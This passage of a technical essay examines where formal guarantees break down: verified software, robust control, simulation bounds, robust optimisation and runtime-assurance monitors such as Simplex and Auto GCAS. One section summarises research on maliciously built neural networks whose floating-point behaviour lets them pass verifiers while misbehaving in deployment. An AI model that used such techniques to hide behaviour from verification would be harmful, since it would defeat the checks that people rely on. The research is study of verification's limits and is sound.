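Their explanation is that one programming mistake is enough to cause a bug in ordinary code, while a bug in verified code also requires a mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides the first. An earlier study by Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in compilers, which translate source code into a form that computers can run. Of more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, 11 were in CompCert, which is formally verified. Yang and colleagues concluded that verification reduces bugs but doesn't replace testing.

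Testing can focus on the small part of a system that the proof assumes is correct. Fonseca and colleagues' tests of the shim layer, the specification and the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. One method was to break the program deliberately and check that verification failed, as they had done with IronFleet's seven lines.

### Network verifiers and floating-point arithmetic

In verified distributed systems, most of the problems were in unverified code next to the verified part. In neural networks, the verified part itself can also use different arithmetic from the proof. A network verifier tries to prove that no small change to an image, such as a slight change in each pixel's brightness, will alter the network's label. Most verifiers assume that the network calculates with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number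 of digits, so the computer rounds the result after every operation.

Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0, while 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 gives 4. A neural network adds up thousands of numbers, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images the network handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can also vary from one run to the next.

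Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's guarantees. For some images, the verifier MIPVerify certified that no change within the allowed range would alter the label, but they found a change within that range that made the running network mislabel the image. The networks had been trained in the usual way to resist such changes, and the attack altered only the images. By altering the network as well, they also obtained false guarantees from a second verifier, CROWN.

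Rounding errors in an ordinary network are tiny, so they change the label only when two labels have almost equal scores. A proof that the right label always leads by more than the largest possible rounding error would remain valid on the real machine. This lead works like the stability margin of a feedback loop, which also requires a limit on the size of the error. Someone who designs a network maliciously can make its rounding errors as harmful as they like.

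*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. One network recognised 98.11% of handwritten test digits at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. The researchers tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight caught the altered networks that were easiest to detect, but each certified some images on others, even though the hidden behaviour could change the label.

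Several of these verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds always contain the exact real-number result. Szász and colleagues proved that a computer running the network can still produce a result outside those bounds if it adds the numbers in a different order from the verifier. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't prevent this, because the deployed network still rounds.

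The guarantee can hold if the network always performs its operations in the same known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. This rules out much ordinary parallel hardware, or at least requires engineers to configure it so that every run is identical. Jia and Rinard suggest instead using quantised networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, for which engineers can bound the rounding error. They don't offer a verifier that covers every possible order of operations, and they suspect that finding the orders that give the largest and smallest results is computationally intractable in general.

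## Bounds that depend on how wrong the model is

Some guarantees allow for modelling error by holding for every model in an uncertainty set. Others include the error as a term in the bound, so the guarantee weakens as the model gets worse. Both kinds require a limit on how wrong the model is, and somebody has to estimate that limit.

### The small-gain theorem

Robust control is the branch of control theory that designs for an uncertainty set. It represents the system as a feedback loop with a known part *M* and an unknown part Δ, the modelling error. The gain of each part at a given frequency is the factor by which it scales a sine wave of that frequency. The peak gain over all frequencies is the H-infinity norm, written ‖*M*‖∞ for *M*. According to Scherer's *Theory of Robust Control*, this is also the largest factor by which a stable linear system can magnify any signal of finite energy.

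NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, states the small-gain theorem for *M* and Δ that are both linear, stable and time-invariant, with the peak gain of Δ below 1. The loop is stable for every such Δ if and only if ‖*M*‖∞ is at most 1.

The first half holds because a wave shrinks on every trip round the loop, whatever its timing, as it does with the microphone and loudspeaker when *k* is below 1. For the second half, suppose *M* has a gain of 1.25 at some frequency. An opponent can then build a Δ with a gain of 0.8 at that frequency and the right delay for the wave to return unchanged.

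To use the theorem on a plant, engineers often write the real plant as the nominal one, *G*, multiplied by 1 + *W*Δ. The weight *W* is the largest relative error at each frequency. A weight of 0.3 means that the real response may differ from the model's by up to 30%, in size, timing or both. With a controller *K* and *L* = *GK*, the real loop reaches the edge of instability when

1 + *L*(1 + *W*Δ) = 0

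Dividing by 1 + *L* gives

1 + *TW*Δ = 0, where *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

*T* is called the complementary sensitivity because it and the sensitivity *S* add up to 1. −*WT* takes the place of *M* in the theorem, so the loop is stable for every permitted error exactly when the nominal loop is stable and *W*|*T*| is at most 1 at every frequency. Where the error can be 30%, |*T*| can be as high as 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Where the error can be 1,000%, |*T*| must be 0.1 or less, so the loop has to respond weakly at frequencies where the model is poor.

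For the LQR, |*S*| never exceeds 1, so |*T*| never exceeds 2 and the loop stays stable for any relative model error below 50%. In Doyle's LQG example with *d* = *f* = 10, |*T*| is 100 at zero frequency, which matches the example's gain margin of 1%.

NASA's worked example shows that a loop can have a good phase margin and still fail this test. The model's error is 10% at low frequencies and rises steadily above 2 rad/s. A slow controller, with a bandwidth of 6 rad/s, has a peak *W*|*T*| of 0.3, so the loop would stay stable even if the errors were about three times as large as assumed. A faster one, with a bandwidth of 30 rad/s, has a phase margin of 76 degrees but a peak of 1.42, at 199 rad/s. At that frequency the error can be almost ten times as large as the modelled response, and an error 0.7 times the permitted size makes the loop oscillate.

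### Choosing the size of the error

In *Robust Control*, Wu requires the weight at every frequency to be at least as large as the relative gap between the nominal plant and any plant that might be the real one. Designers find the possible plants by varying the parameters within their tolerances or by measuring several copies of the hardware. The course notes *Uncertainty (in) modelling* give ±10% and three standard deviations as typical ranges, and add that parameters can drift over time without anyone measuring them.

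In the adaptive control example of Rohrs and colleagues, the neglected fast poles change the plant's response by 13% at 1 rad/s and by 113% at 16.1 rad/s. With the ideal gains held fixed, *W*|*T*| peaks at only about 0.21, so the test correctly predicts a stable loop. But a designer has to know about the fast poles to calculate *W*. The test also doesn't cover the adaptive controller, whose gains change as it runs.

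MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) says that the exact range of the error at each frequency is hard to track, so designers usually settle for one rough set for all frequencies. The lecture's version of the theorem also requires the real loop to have the same number of unstable poles as the nominal one. Suppose *x*, without control, shrinks at the rate 0.1*x* in the model but grows at the rate 0.1*x* in reality. The two plants respond almost identically to fast commands, but no weight *W*, however large, makes the set include the real plant, because the relative error is unstable.

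### Structured uncertainty and μ-analysis

When a plant has several inputs, Δ is a matrix, and the form of the error can matter as much as its size. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) includes a plant with two inputs and two outputs. The first output changes at a rate equal to the first input plus ten times the second, and the second output changes at a rate equal to the second input. The controller sets each input to the negative of the matching output.

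If each input has its own separate error, the loop tolerates any relative error below 100% in both at once. Now suppose that a fraction *c* of the first command leaks into the second input. The characteristic polynomial becomes

*s*² + (2 + 10*c*)*s* + 1

so a leak of −20% is enough to put the loop on the edge of instability. The leak gives the first output a path to the second, and the factor of ten amplifies its effect on the way back. The small-gain theorem allows Δ to be any matrix, including those with leaks, and it gives a margin of only 19.6%. NASA leaves it to the engineer to decide whether such a leak is physically possible.

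The structured singular value, written μ, accounts for which forms of model error are permitted. At each frequency, 1/μ is the size of the smallest permitted error that brings the loop to the edge of instability. If the error can be any matrix, the μ test is the same as the small-gain test. Software usually computes lower and upper bounds on μ, not its exact value.

With μ, engineers can also work directly with uncertain physical parameters. Another plant in the lecture has a lightly damped vibration at 13 rad/s, with 20% uncertainty in both frequency and damping. One controller responds weakly at high frequencies. It has a phase margin of 55 degrees and tolerates errors of about 63% in the two parameters. The other uses a notch filter, which blocks signals close to 13 rad/s so that the loop can respond faster elsewhere. It has a larger phase margin, 65 degrees, but fails when the parameters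 are wrong by only 3.7%, because the notch no longer lines up with the vibration.

A loop that remains stable for the whole uncertainty set may still perform poorly. In NASA's last example, the loop could remain stable under 2.2 times the modelled uncertainty, but even within the modelled uncertainty, the peak gain from the command to the tracking error could rise from 1.13 to 2.16.

### Robust controllers that were fragile

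These tests cover errors in the plant and assume that the controller matches its design exactly. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, used examples to show that the standard optimal and robust design methods, including H-infinity and μ, can produce controllers that fail after tiny changes to their own coefficients. Such changes occur when a computer rounds a coefficient or an engineer retunes the controller on site.

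In Keel and Bhattacharyya's first example, the designer wanted the loop to tolerate the largest possible rise in gain. The resulting controller tolerated a rise to 3.5 times the nominal value, but the loop became unstable if the gain fell by 0.1%. Another example was a magnetic suspension system whose controller, by their measure, could tolerate a change of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent in its coefficients.

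Mäkilä replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). He objected that the problem was well known, that the examples were badly chosen, that a different optimisation criterion would fix it, and that a different implementation would too. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points in the same publication. In *Fragility and robustness*, a case study of a paper machine, Paattilammi and Makila (1999) accepted that fragility can be a problem if designers choose the criterion and the implementation carelessly.

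Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited* (2007), recalculated the examples and found that the tiny figure for the suspension system came from the way Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured fragility. Keel and Bhattacharyya had found the shortest change to the vector of the controller's 14 coefficients that destabilises the loop, then divided its length by the length of the whole vector. Because the largest coefficient is about 8 × 10¹⁷, almost any change looks minute by this measure. The change they found consists almost entirely of an 80% reduction in one coefficient, whose value is 1,468. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerated 6.58%.

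The first example remained fragile. By the new measure its tolerance rose from 0.00002% to 0.04%, and a version of the controller that corrected an error in the published calculation tolerated 0.14%. An ordinary resistor with a 1% tolerance could vary by more than that. Moreira and Basilio blame the criterion, because designing only for a rise in gain leaves the loop close to instability if the gain falls. When they minimised the peak of |*S*| instead, the new controller tolerated changes of 14.2% in its coefficients and any gain between 0.75 and 1.5 times nominal. They still used H-infinity optimisation, so their result supports Mäkilä's point about the criterion, but it doesn't refute Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning that an unchecked optimal controller can be fragile.

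### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning programs often train in a simulator and then act in the real world. The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's value in the simulator can be from its real value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002.

Suppose each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is *γ*. A policy's value then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 100 for *γ* = 0.99. Under the policy, the next state has the probabilities *P* in reality and *P̂* in the simulator. In every state, the absolute differences between *P* and *P̂* add up to at most *ε*, which is called their L1 distance and is twice the total variation distance. The rewards *r* are the same in both. With sums over the possible next states, the two values of a state are

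*V* = *r* + *γ* Σ *P V* and *V̂* = *r* + *γ* Σ *P̂ V̂*

and the difference between them is

*V* − *V̂* = *γ* Σ (*P* − *P̂*)*V* + *γ* Σ *P̂*(*V* − *V̂*)

Let *D* be the largest difference in any state. The last term is at most *γD* in size, because it is a discounted average of such differences. In the term before it, *P* − *P̂* adds up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every value of *V* changes nothing. Subtracting the midpoint, 1/(2(1 − *γ*)), leaves values no larger than that in size, so this term is at most *γε*/(2(1 − *γ*)). Therefore

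*D* ≤ *γε*/(2(1 − *γ*)) + *γD*

and solving for *D* gives

*D* ≤ *γε*/(2(1 − *γ*)²)

The square in the denominator makes the bound grow quickly. At *γ* = 0.99, an *ε* of 0.001 allows an error of about 5 out of 100. An *ε* of 0.02 allows an error of 99, which makes the bound practically uninformative.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that much of this growth comes from the proof. The recursion assumes that the simulator can misplace a further *ε*/2 of the probability at every step, so after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They tracked the overlap between the real and simulated distributions instead, which after *t* steps is at least (1 − *ε*/2)ᵗ. With equal rewards, their bound is

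1/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*/2))

| L1 error *ε* | Simulation lemma, *γ* = 0.99 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.005 | 24.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

A simple example reaches this bound, so no better one is possible from *ε* and *γ* alone. The real process stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the simulator, the process has probability *ε*/2 at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. Knowing that the error is 0.02 is therefore informative, but an uncertainty of 50 points out of 100 is too large for most purposes.

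Errors in the rewards matter less. Simulator rewards that are wrong by up to 0.001 add only 0.1 to the original lemma's bound at *γ* = 0.99. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly separates the two effects. Its "response error" is a wrong reward in the right state, and its "state-displacement error" comes from the simulator being in the wrong state.

The bound holds for every policy, including the one an optimiser picks because it scores highest in the simulator. The simulated value is at most *D* too low for the policy that is best in reality, and at most *D* too high for the policy picked. The picked policy's real value is therefore at most 2*D* below the best, or about 9.4 out of 100 at *ε* = 0.001.

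*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a version of this bound for a fixed number of steps and a final reward between 0 and 1. If the total variation error is at most 0.005 per step, the error after 40 steps is at most 0.2 plus any error in judging the final state. If the best candidate truly leads the second best by more than twice the total error, the model is certain to rank it first.

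The *ε* in the lemma has to hold in every state, and ensuring that takes a lot of data. Suppose a process has ten states and we estimate its transition probabilities by counting. By a standard concentration inequality, about 58,000 observations of an action in a given state are enough to bring the L1 error for that pair below 0.02 with 99% probability. For an error below 0.001, the same inequality gives about 23 million. Both figures assume that the process doesn't change between when we collect the counts and when we use the estimates.

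Developers usually measure a simulator's error only on the states that some earlier policy visited. For this case, the survey gives a second form of the lemma that uses the average error on those states and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the old one. An optimiser can increase the added term by moving the policy towards states where nobody has checked the simulator.

### How quickly the loss grows with the error

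The simulation lemma covers the worst case, and for some systems the loss is much smaller. The simplest way to control an unknown linear plant is certainty equivalence, in which the designer estimates a model from data and then treats it as exact. Horia Mania, Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that, for both LQR and LQG, the excess cost is of order *ε*² when the parameter error *ε* is small enough. An earlier method that explicitly allowed for model uncertainty had a guarantee of order *ε*.

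The one-state plant from the LQR section shows why the loss is so small. Its state changes at the rate *x* + *u*, and the cost is 3*x*² + *u*². Starting from *x* = 1, the best gain, 3, gives a total cost of 3. If the designer estimates the plant's growth rate at 1.1 instead of 1, the gain becomes 3.15 and the cost rises by 0.0054. With an estimate of 1.01, the cost rises by 0.00006. The cost curve is flat at its minimum, so reducing the error tenfold reduces the loss about a hundredfold. Since the error of an estimate usually halves when the amount of data quadruples, the excess cost is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data.

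The bound also requires *ε* to be small enough. If the designer estimates the growth rate at −1 or below, the gain is at most 1, which is too weak to stabilise the real plant, and the cost is infinite. For a fragile LQG loop, *ε* may have to be much less than 1%.

In the LQR result, the real plant belongs to the assumed family of linear models, so more data bring the error towards zero. When the model is misspecified, no amount of data can bring the error to zero. Suppose a program predicts the reward of each action as a weighted sum of *d* features, and even the best weights leave an error of up to *ε*. In 2020, Simon Du and colleagues showed that such a program may need exponentially many samples to find a good policy. Tor Lattimore and colleagues then applied the same construction to a single decision.

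Suppose one action has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. Each action's features form a vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly at right angles, with an absolute inner product of at most *ε*. A linear model whose weights equal the rewarding action's vector predicts exactly 1 for that action and within *ε* of 0 for the others, so its error is at most *ε*. But a learner who tries an action and gets no reward has ruled out only that action. With *d* features, there can be at least about exp(*dε*²/4) such vectors. For *ε* = 0.25, that is 6 million actions with 1,000 features and 37 trillion with 2,000. On average, the learner has to try about half of them to find the one with the reward.

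Lattimore and colleagues also proved that if the learner tries a well-chosen, fairly small set of actions and fits the weights by least squares, its loss is at most about 2*ε*(1 + √*d*). With 1,000 features, this limit is about 65*ε*. It is useful when *ε* is 0.001, where it equals 0.065, but when *ε* is 0.25 it is 16, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1. Keeping the loss well below *ε*√*d* can take exponentially many trials. For reinforcement learning, their guarantee also contains a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*)², which is 10,000 at *γ* = 0.99.

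Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying guarantees for linear features to arbitrary features from a deep network can create false confidence. He suggests a test based on the Bellman residual, the gap between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The developer fits the values on data from a random policy and checks whether the residuals on separate data grow with the length of the task. If they do, the features are inadequate. If they don't, the features may still be inadequate. In the example with 6 million actions, a learner that has tried a thousand of them has probably seen only zeros, and weights of zero fit those data perfectly.

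### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the idea of an uncertainty set to data. The decision maker considers every distribution close to the observed one and picks the decision with the best worst-case average. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If every bus journey takes a minute longer, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new journey times is one minute, while the total variation distance, which limits the loss of conformal coverage, can be at its maximum of 1. A Wasserstein ball of radius *ρ* contains every distribution within *ρ* of the sample, including those with outcomes that nobody has observed.

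For a portfolio with weights *w*, the worst case in the ball moves every recorded return by *ρ* in the direction that hurts most. The worst-case average return is

estimated return − *ρ*‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Take the two nearly identical assets from the portfolio example, with estimated returns of 9% and 8%. The optimiser chose weights of 635% and −535%, for an estimated return of 14.4%. With a radius of one percentage point, the worst case for this portfolio is about 6.0%, while the worst case for equal weights is 7.8%. The robust rule therefore rejects the extreme portfolio without knowing which estimate is wrong.

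The radius is the assumed limit on the model's error. One way to choose it is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. In more than two dimensions, however, the distance between the sample's distribution and the true one can shrink as slowly as *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of observations and *d* the number of dimensions. With ten assets, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. A smaller radius, of order 1/√*N*, is often enough if the guarantee only has to cover the chosen decision's performance. For one asset with a standard deviation of 20% a year, ten years of data leave a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points in the average return, so the one-point radius used above would be far too small.

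In practice, analysts often try several radii and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This accounts for sampling error, but the held-out data usually come from the same period as the rest, so analysts can't use them to tell how large the radius should be for a financial crisis that hasn't happened yet.

A larger radius also lowers the average return when the estimates are right. Suppose two assets return 12% and 8% on average, as estimated, and the investor can't sell short. An investor interested only in the average return would put everything in the first and earn 12%. With a radius of ten points, the robust rule puts about 65% there and earns 10.6%. As the radius grows, the weights approach an equal split regardless of the estimates.

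### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition for an optimum can't hold, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer best. They were studying economic policy, where a government may be unable to remove one tariff or monopoly and has to decide what to do about the others. Designers are often tempted to keep the rest of an optimal design when one of its assumptions fails, and this result shows that doing so can be a mistake.

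For example, suppose a designer wants to maximise

−(*x* − 1)² − (*y* − 1)² − (*x* − 1)(*y* − 1)

The maximum is 0, at *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. If *x* is stuck at 0, keeping *y* at 1 gives −1, but moving it to 1.5 gives −0.75. The last term links the two variables, so an error in *x* changes the best value of *y*. Without that term, the best value would still be 1, and with the opposite sign it would be 0.5. A designer who knows that *x* is wrong but not how the two variables interact can't tell which way to move *y*.

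Loop transfer recovery relies on the same effect, since a filter that is no longer optimal for the actual noise can make the loop more robust to gain errors.

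## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A robust design is conservative all the time, even if the errors it guards against are rare. Engineers can instead rely on a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions, monitor those conditions during operation, and switch to something safer before the conditions stop holding. This approach, called runtime assurance, lets them use a controller that nobody can verify, provided that a simpler one can take over in time.

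### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha set out the best-known design of this kind in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose developers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. A checker then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and users get the extra speed whenever it works.

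It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but a monitor often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the system could still recover after carrying the command out. It has four parts:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. It could be a neural network or a person.
- The baseline controller is simple enough to verify.
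- The recoverable region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe.
- The switching rule decides which controller's command reaches the plant.

At each step, the system estimates the plant's state from its sensors, and both controllers compute a command. The switching rule predicts where the advanced controller's command could lead. If the plant is certain to stay in the recoverable region, the system applies that command. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

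Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The backup on Ariane 5, by contrast, ran the same software as the unit it was supposed to replace. But making the backup different isn't enough. Foo's slides, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise Sha's 2001 argument that reliability depends less on diversity than on a simple, reliable core.

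Engineers still have to verify part of the system. According to Sha, faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the baseline controller or the switching software, the baseline controller must run on time, and it must work correctly under every fault the designers assumed possible.

### Switching before the edge of the region

A vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The recoverable region contains every state in which the distance *d* to the obstacle is at least *v*²/10, where *v* is the vehicle's speed.

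A monitor that switches controllers when the obstacle is 40 metres away switches too late. If detection and handover take half a second, the vehicle covers another 10 metres before it starts to brake, so the monitor must act at 50 metres. If the advanced controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that half second, the distance rises to about 57 metres. If the monitor also checks only every tenth of a second, the distance rises to about 60 metres.

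Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, distinguishes being safe now from being able to stay safe. A car 3 metres from a wall and approaching it at 3 m/s is safe now but would hit the wall a second later. In her example, the baseline controller must keep a car 0.5 metres from the wall, the advanced controller must keep it 0.75 metres away, and the estimate of the car's position must be accurate to 0.25 metres. The extra 0.25 metres covers the largest error in the estimate but leaves no room for delay, and a car heading for the wall at 3 m/s would cross that distance in less than a tenth of a second.

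For a complicated plant, it can be hard to find the recoverable region at all. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are functions that stay at or below zero for as long as the baseline controller keeps the plant safe. For the braking vehicle, one such function is

*v*²/10 − *d*

Under full braking, *v*²/10 and *d* both fall at the rate *v*, so the function *v*²/10 − *d* stays constant. A vehicle that starts with the function at or below zero therefore stops in time. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, *v*²/10 falls at 0.6*v* while *d* still falls at *v*, so the function rises and the proof no longer applies. If the monitor still switches at 50 metres with half a second of delay, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

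A recovery can also be too slow. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't include a deadline for correcting a dangerous course. When an unstable plant has limited actuators, as a fighter aircraft does, the baseline controller can recover only from a region around the target, which may be small.

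A larger margin makes a late switch less likely but causes more needless switches, in which the vehicle brakes for obstacles that the advanced controller would have steered around.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out under high g-forces or lost track of which way is up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the Simplex pattern, with the pilot as the advanced controller.

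The software keeps predicting the aircraft's path and comparing it with the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot takes over when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 135 metres of height in such a pull-up, and each half second of delay beforehand adds another 50 metres to that loss.

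Pilots also fly low on purpose, so the designers couldn't simply add a large margin. One of the design requirements Air Combat Command lists is that the system should act only when necessary to prevent a collision.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The first two counts are undated and probably differ because their publishers updated them at different times.

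The saves are good evidence that automatic recovery works in service, but they don't give a failure rate, because the counts leave out needless activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but a list of successes can't confirm that percentage.

A monitor that can only warn relies on someone to respond. The US Navy's Super Hornets have a system that warns the pilot about terrain, but it doesn't help a pilot who is unconscious. The Navy said in its 2026 budget request, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports successful tests of a similar system on the older Hornet. According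 to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on Super Hornets and on Growlers, their electronic-warfare version.

Auto GCAS has its own assumptions. As the Air Force Research Laboratory explains, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. If the position or the map is wrong, the recovery can start too late or when there is no danger.

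### Declared operating envelopes

A computer can calculate a recoverable region from speeds and distances, but conditions such as weather and road type are easier to list. SAE J3016, a voluntary standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls this list the operational design domain. For example, a carmaker might declare that a system works only on motorways, in dry weather and at speeds up to 130 km/h.

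When a car is about to leave its domain, a Level 3 system prompts a person to take over, while a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe state without human help, usually by stopping. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane keeping in the countries that apply it, has covered speeds up to 130 km/h since 2023. Under this regulation, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. The car's map can show the end of a motorway that far ahead, but sudden fog may give no warning. If that happens, the system has to either drive outside its declared domain until the driver responds or stop sooner.

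The standards body ASTM International published F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and broadened it in 2021 to cover aircraft systems in general. The standard follows the Simplex pattern, in which a monitor checks whether a complex function is keeping the aircraft within predefined limits, and a switch selects a recovery function if it isn't. Engineers need strong evidence that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function work, but can accept weaker evidence for the complex function. F3269 is a consensus standard, so it binds a manufacturer only where a regulator or customer requires it.

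### Fallbacks for learned controllers

Many learned controllers have no verified baseline and no proven recoverable region. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) therefore built a fallback from test results. They studied three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data; and Park, which distributes jobs among servers.

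The program ReGuard searches for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written methods. This comparison excludes outages in which every method would fail. In one scenario, a fast connection occasionally lost packets, and the learned controller Sage slowed down so much after each loss that it sent 94% less data than BBR, a widely used hand-written method.

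ReGuard then compares the two methods' decisions step by step and turns the differences into simple rules. If the current state matches a rule, the rule adjusts the controller's action in the direction that worked for the hand-written method. Otherwise the controller acts as usual.

The search found conditions in which the three controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. A first set of rules recovered 79% to 85% of that loss without reducing performance under normal conditions, and two further rounds recovered most of the rest. Retraining Sage on difficult conditions recovered only part of the loss and reduced performance under normal conditions.

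The controller's worst shortfall is at least as large as any that ReGuard finds. The limit on how much worse an undiscovered failure could be depends on how close the search came to the worst case and how close the best hand-written method is to the true optimum, both of which are hard to know. The search also covers only the conditions the operator allows. If the operator caps packet loss at 0.01%, the results don't show how the controller would perform on a link that loses 1% of its packets.

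A learning robot can use a fallback during training as well. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained robots with a separate recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot leaves a chosen region around its normal posture. When the program adjusts the learned policy to earn more reward, it counts only the actions that this policy chose. It also trains the learned policy to imitate the recovery policy's successful recoveries. Compared with standard PPO, the method reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots, with ten runs on each, and final performance was as good or better. All the experiments were in simulation and assumed that a recovery controller already existed.

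Daneshmand and colleagues also bound how much adding the recovery policy can change the learned policy's reward. A simple bound of this kind uses the chance that the robot leaves the region, because the robot behaves identically with or without the recovery policy until it first leaves. If it leaves in 2% of episodes and the total reward per episode always lies between 0 and 100, removing the recovery policy can change the average reward by at most 2.

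The bound depends on how much of the time the learned policy would spend outside the region without the recovery policy. During training, developers can observe how often the robot leaves the region, but not what the learned policy would have done next, because the recovery policy always steps in.

### Detecting a change in the data

Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, but no single observation can show that a stream has stopped being exchangeable, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence. Repeating an ordinary statistical test doesn't work well, because if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent tests have a 99.4% chance of raising at least one.

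A test martingale avoids this problem. It is the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against exchangeability at fair odds. Suppose the bus company ranks the error of each new journey prediction among all the errors so far, breaking ties at random. If the journeys are exchangeable, the new error has a 10% chance of being in the largest tenth, whatever the earlier ranks were. (When the number of errors doesn't divide evenly by ten, a random draw settles the borderline case.)

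The gambler starts with a capital of 1. It doubles if the new error is in the largest tenth and otherwise shrinks to 8/9 of its value. The average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average while the journeys remain exchangeable. If large errors become more common, the capital tends to grow.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses Ville's inequality. Under this inequality, the probability that such a capital ever reaches 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. To see why, suppose that many gamblers play and that each stops on reaching 100. The game is still fair, so their average capital is still 1. If more than 1% of them reached 100, those gamblers alone would push the average above 1, because nobody's capital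 can be negative.

The alarm takes longer when the change is small. The table gives the approximate number of journeys before the capital reaches 100, assuming the company has a long record of earlier errors and the change begins when the betting does. The last column uses the best fixed bet for each change, which the company could choose only if it knew its size.

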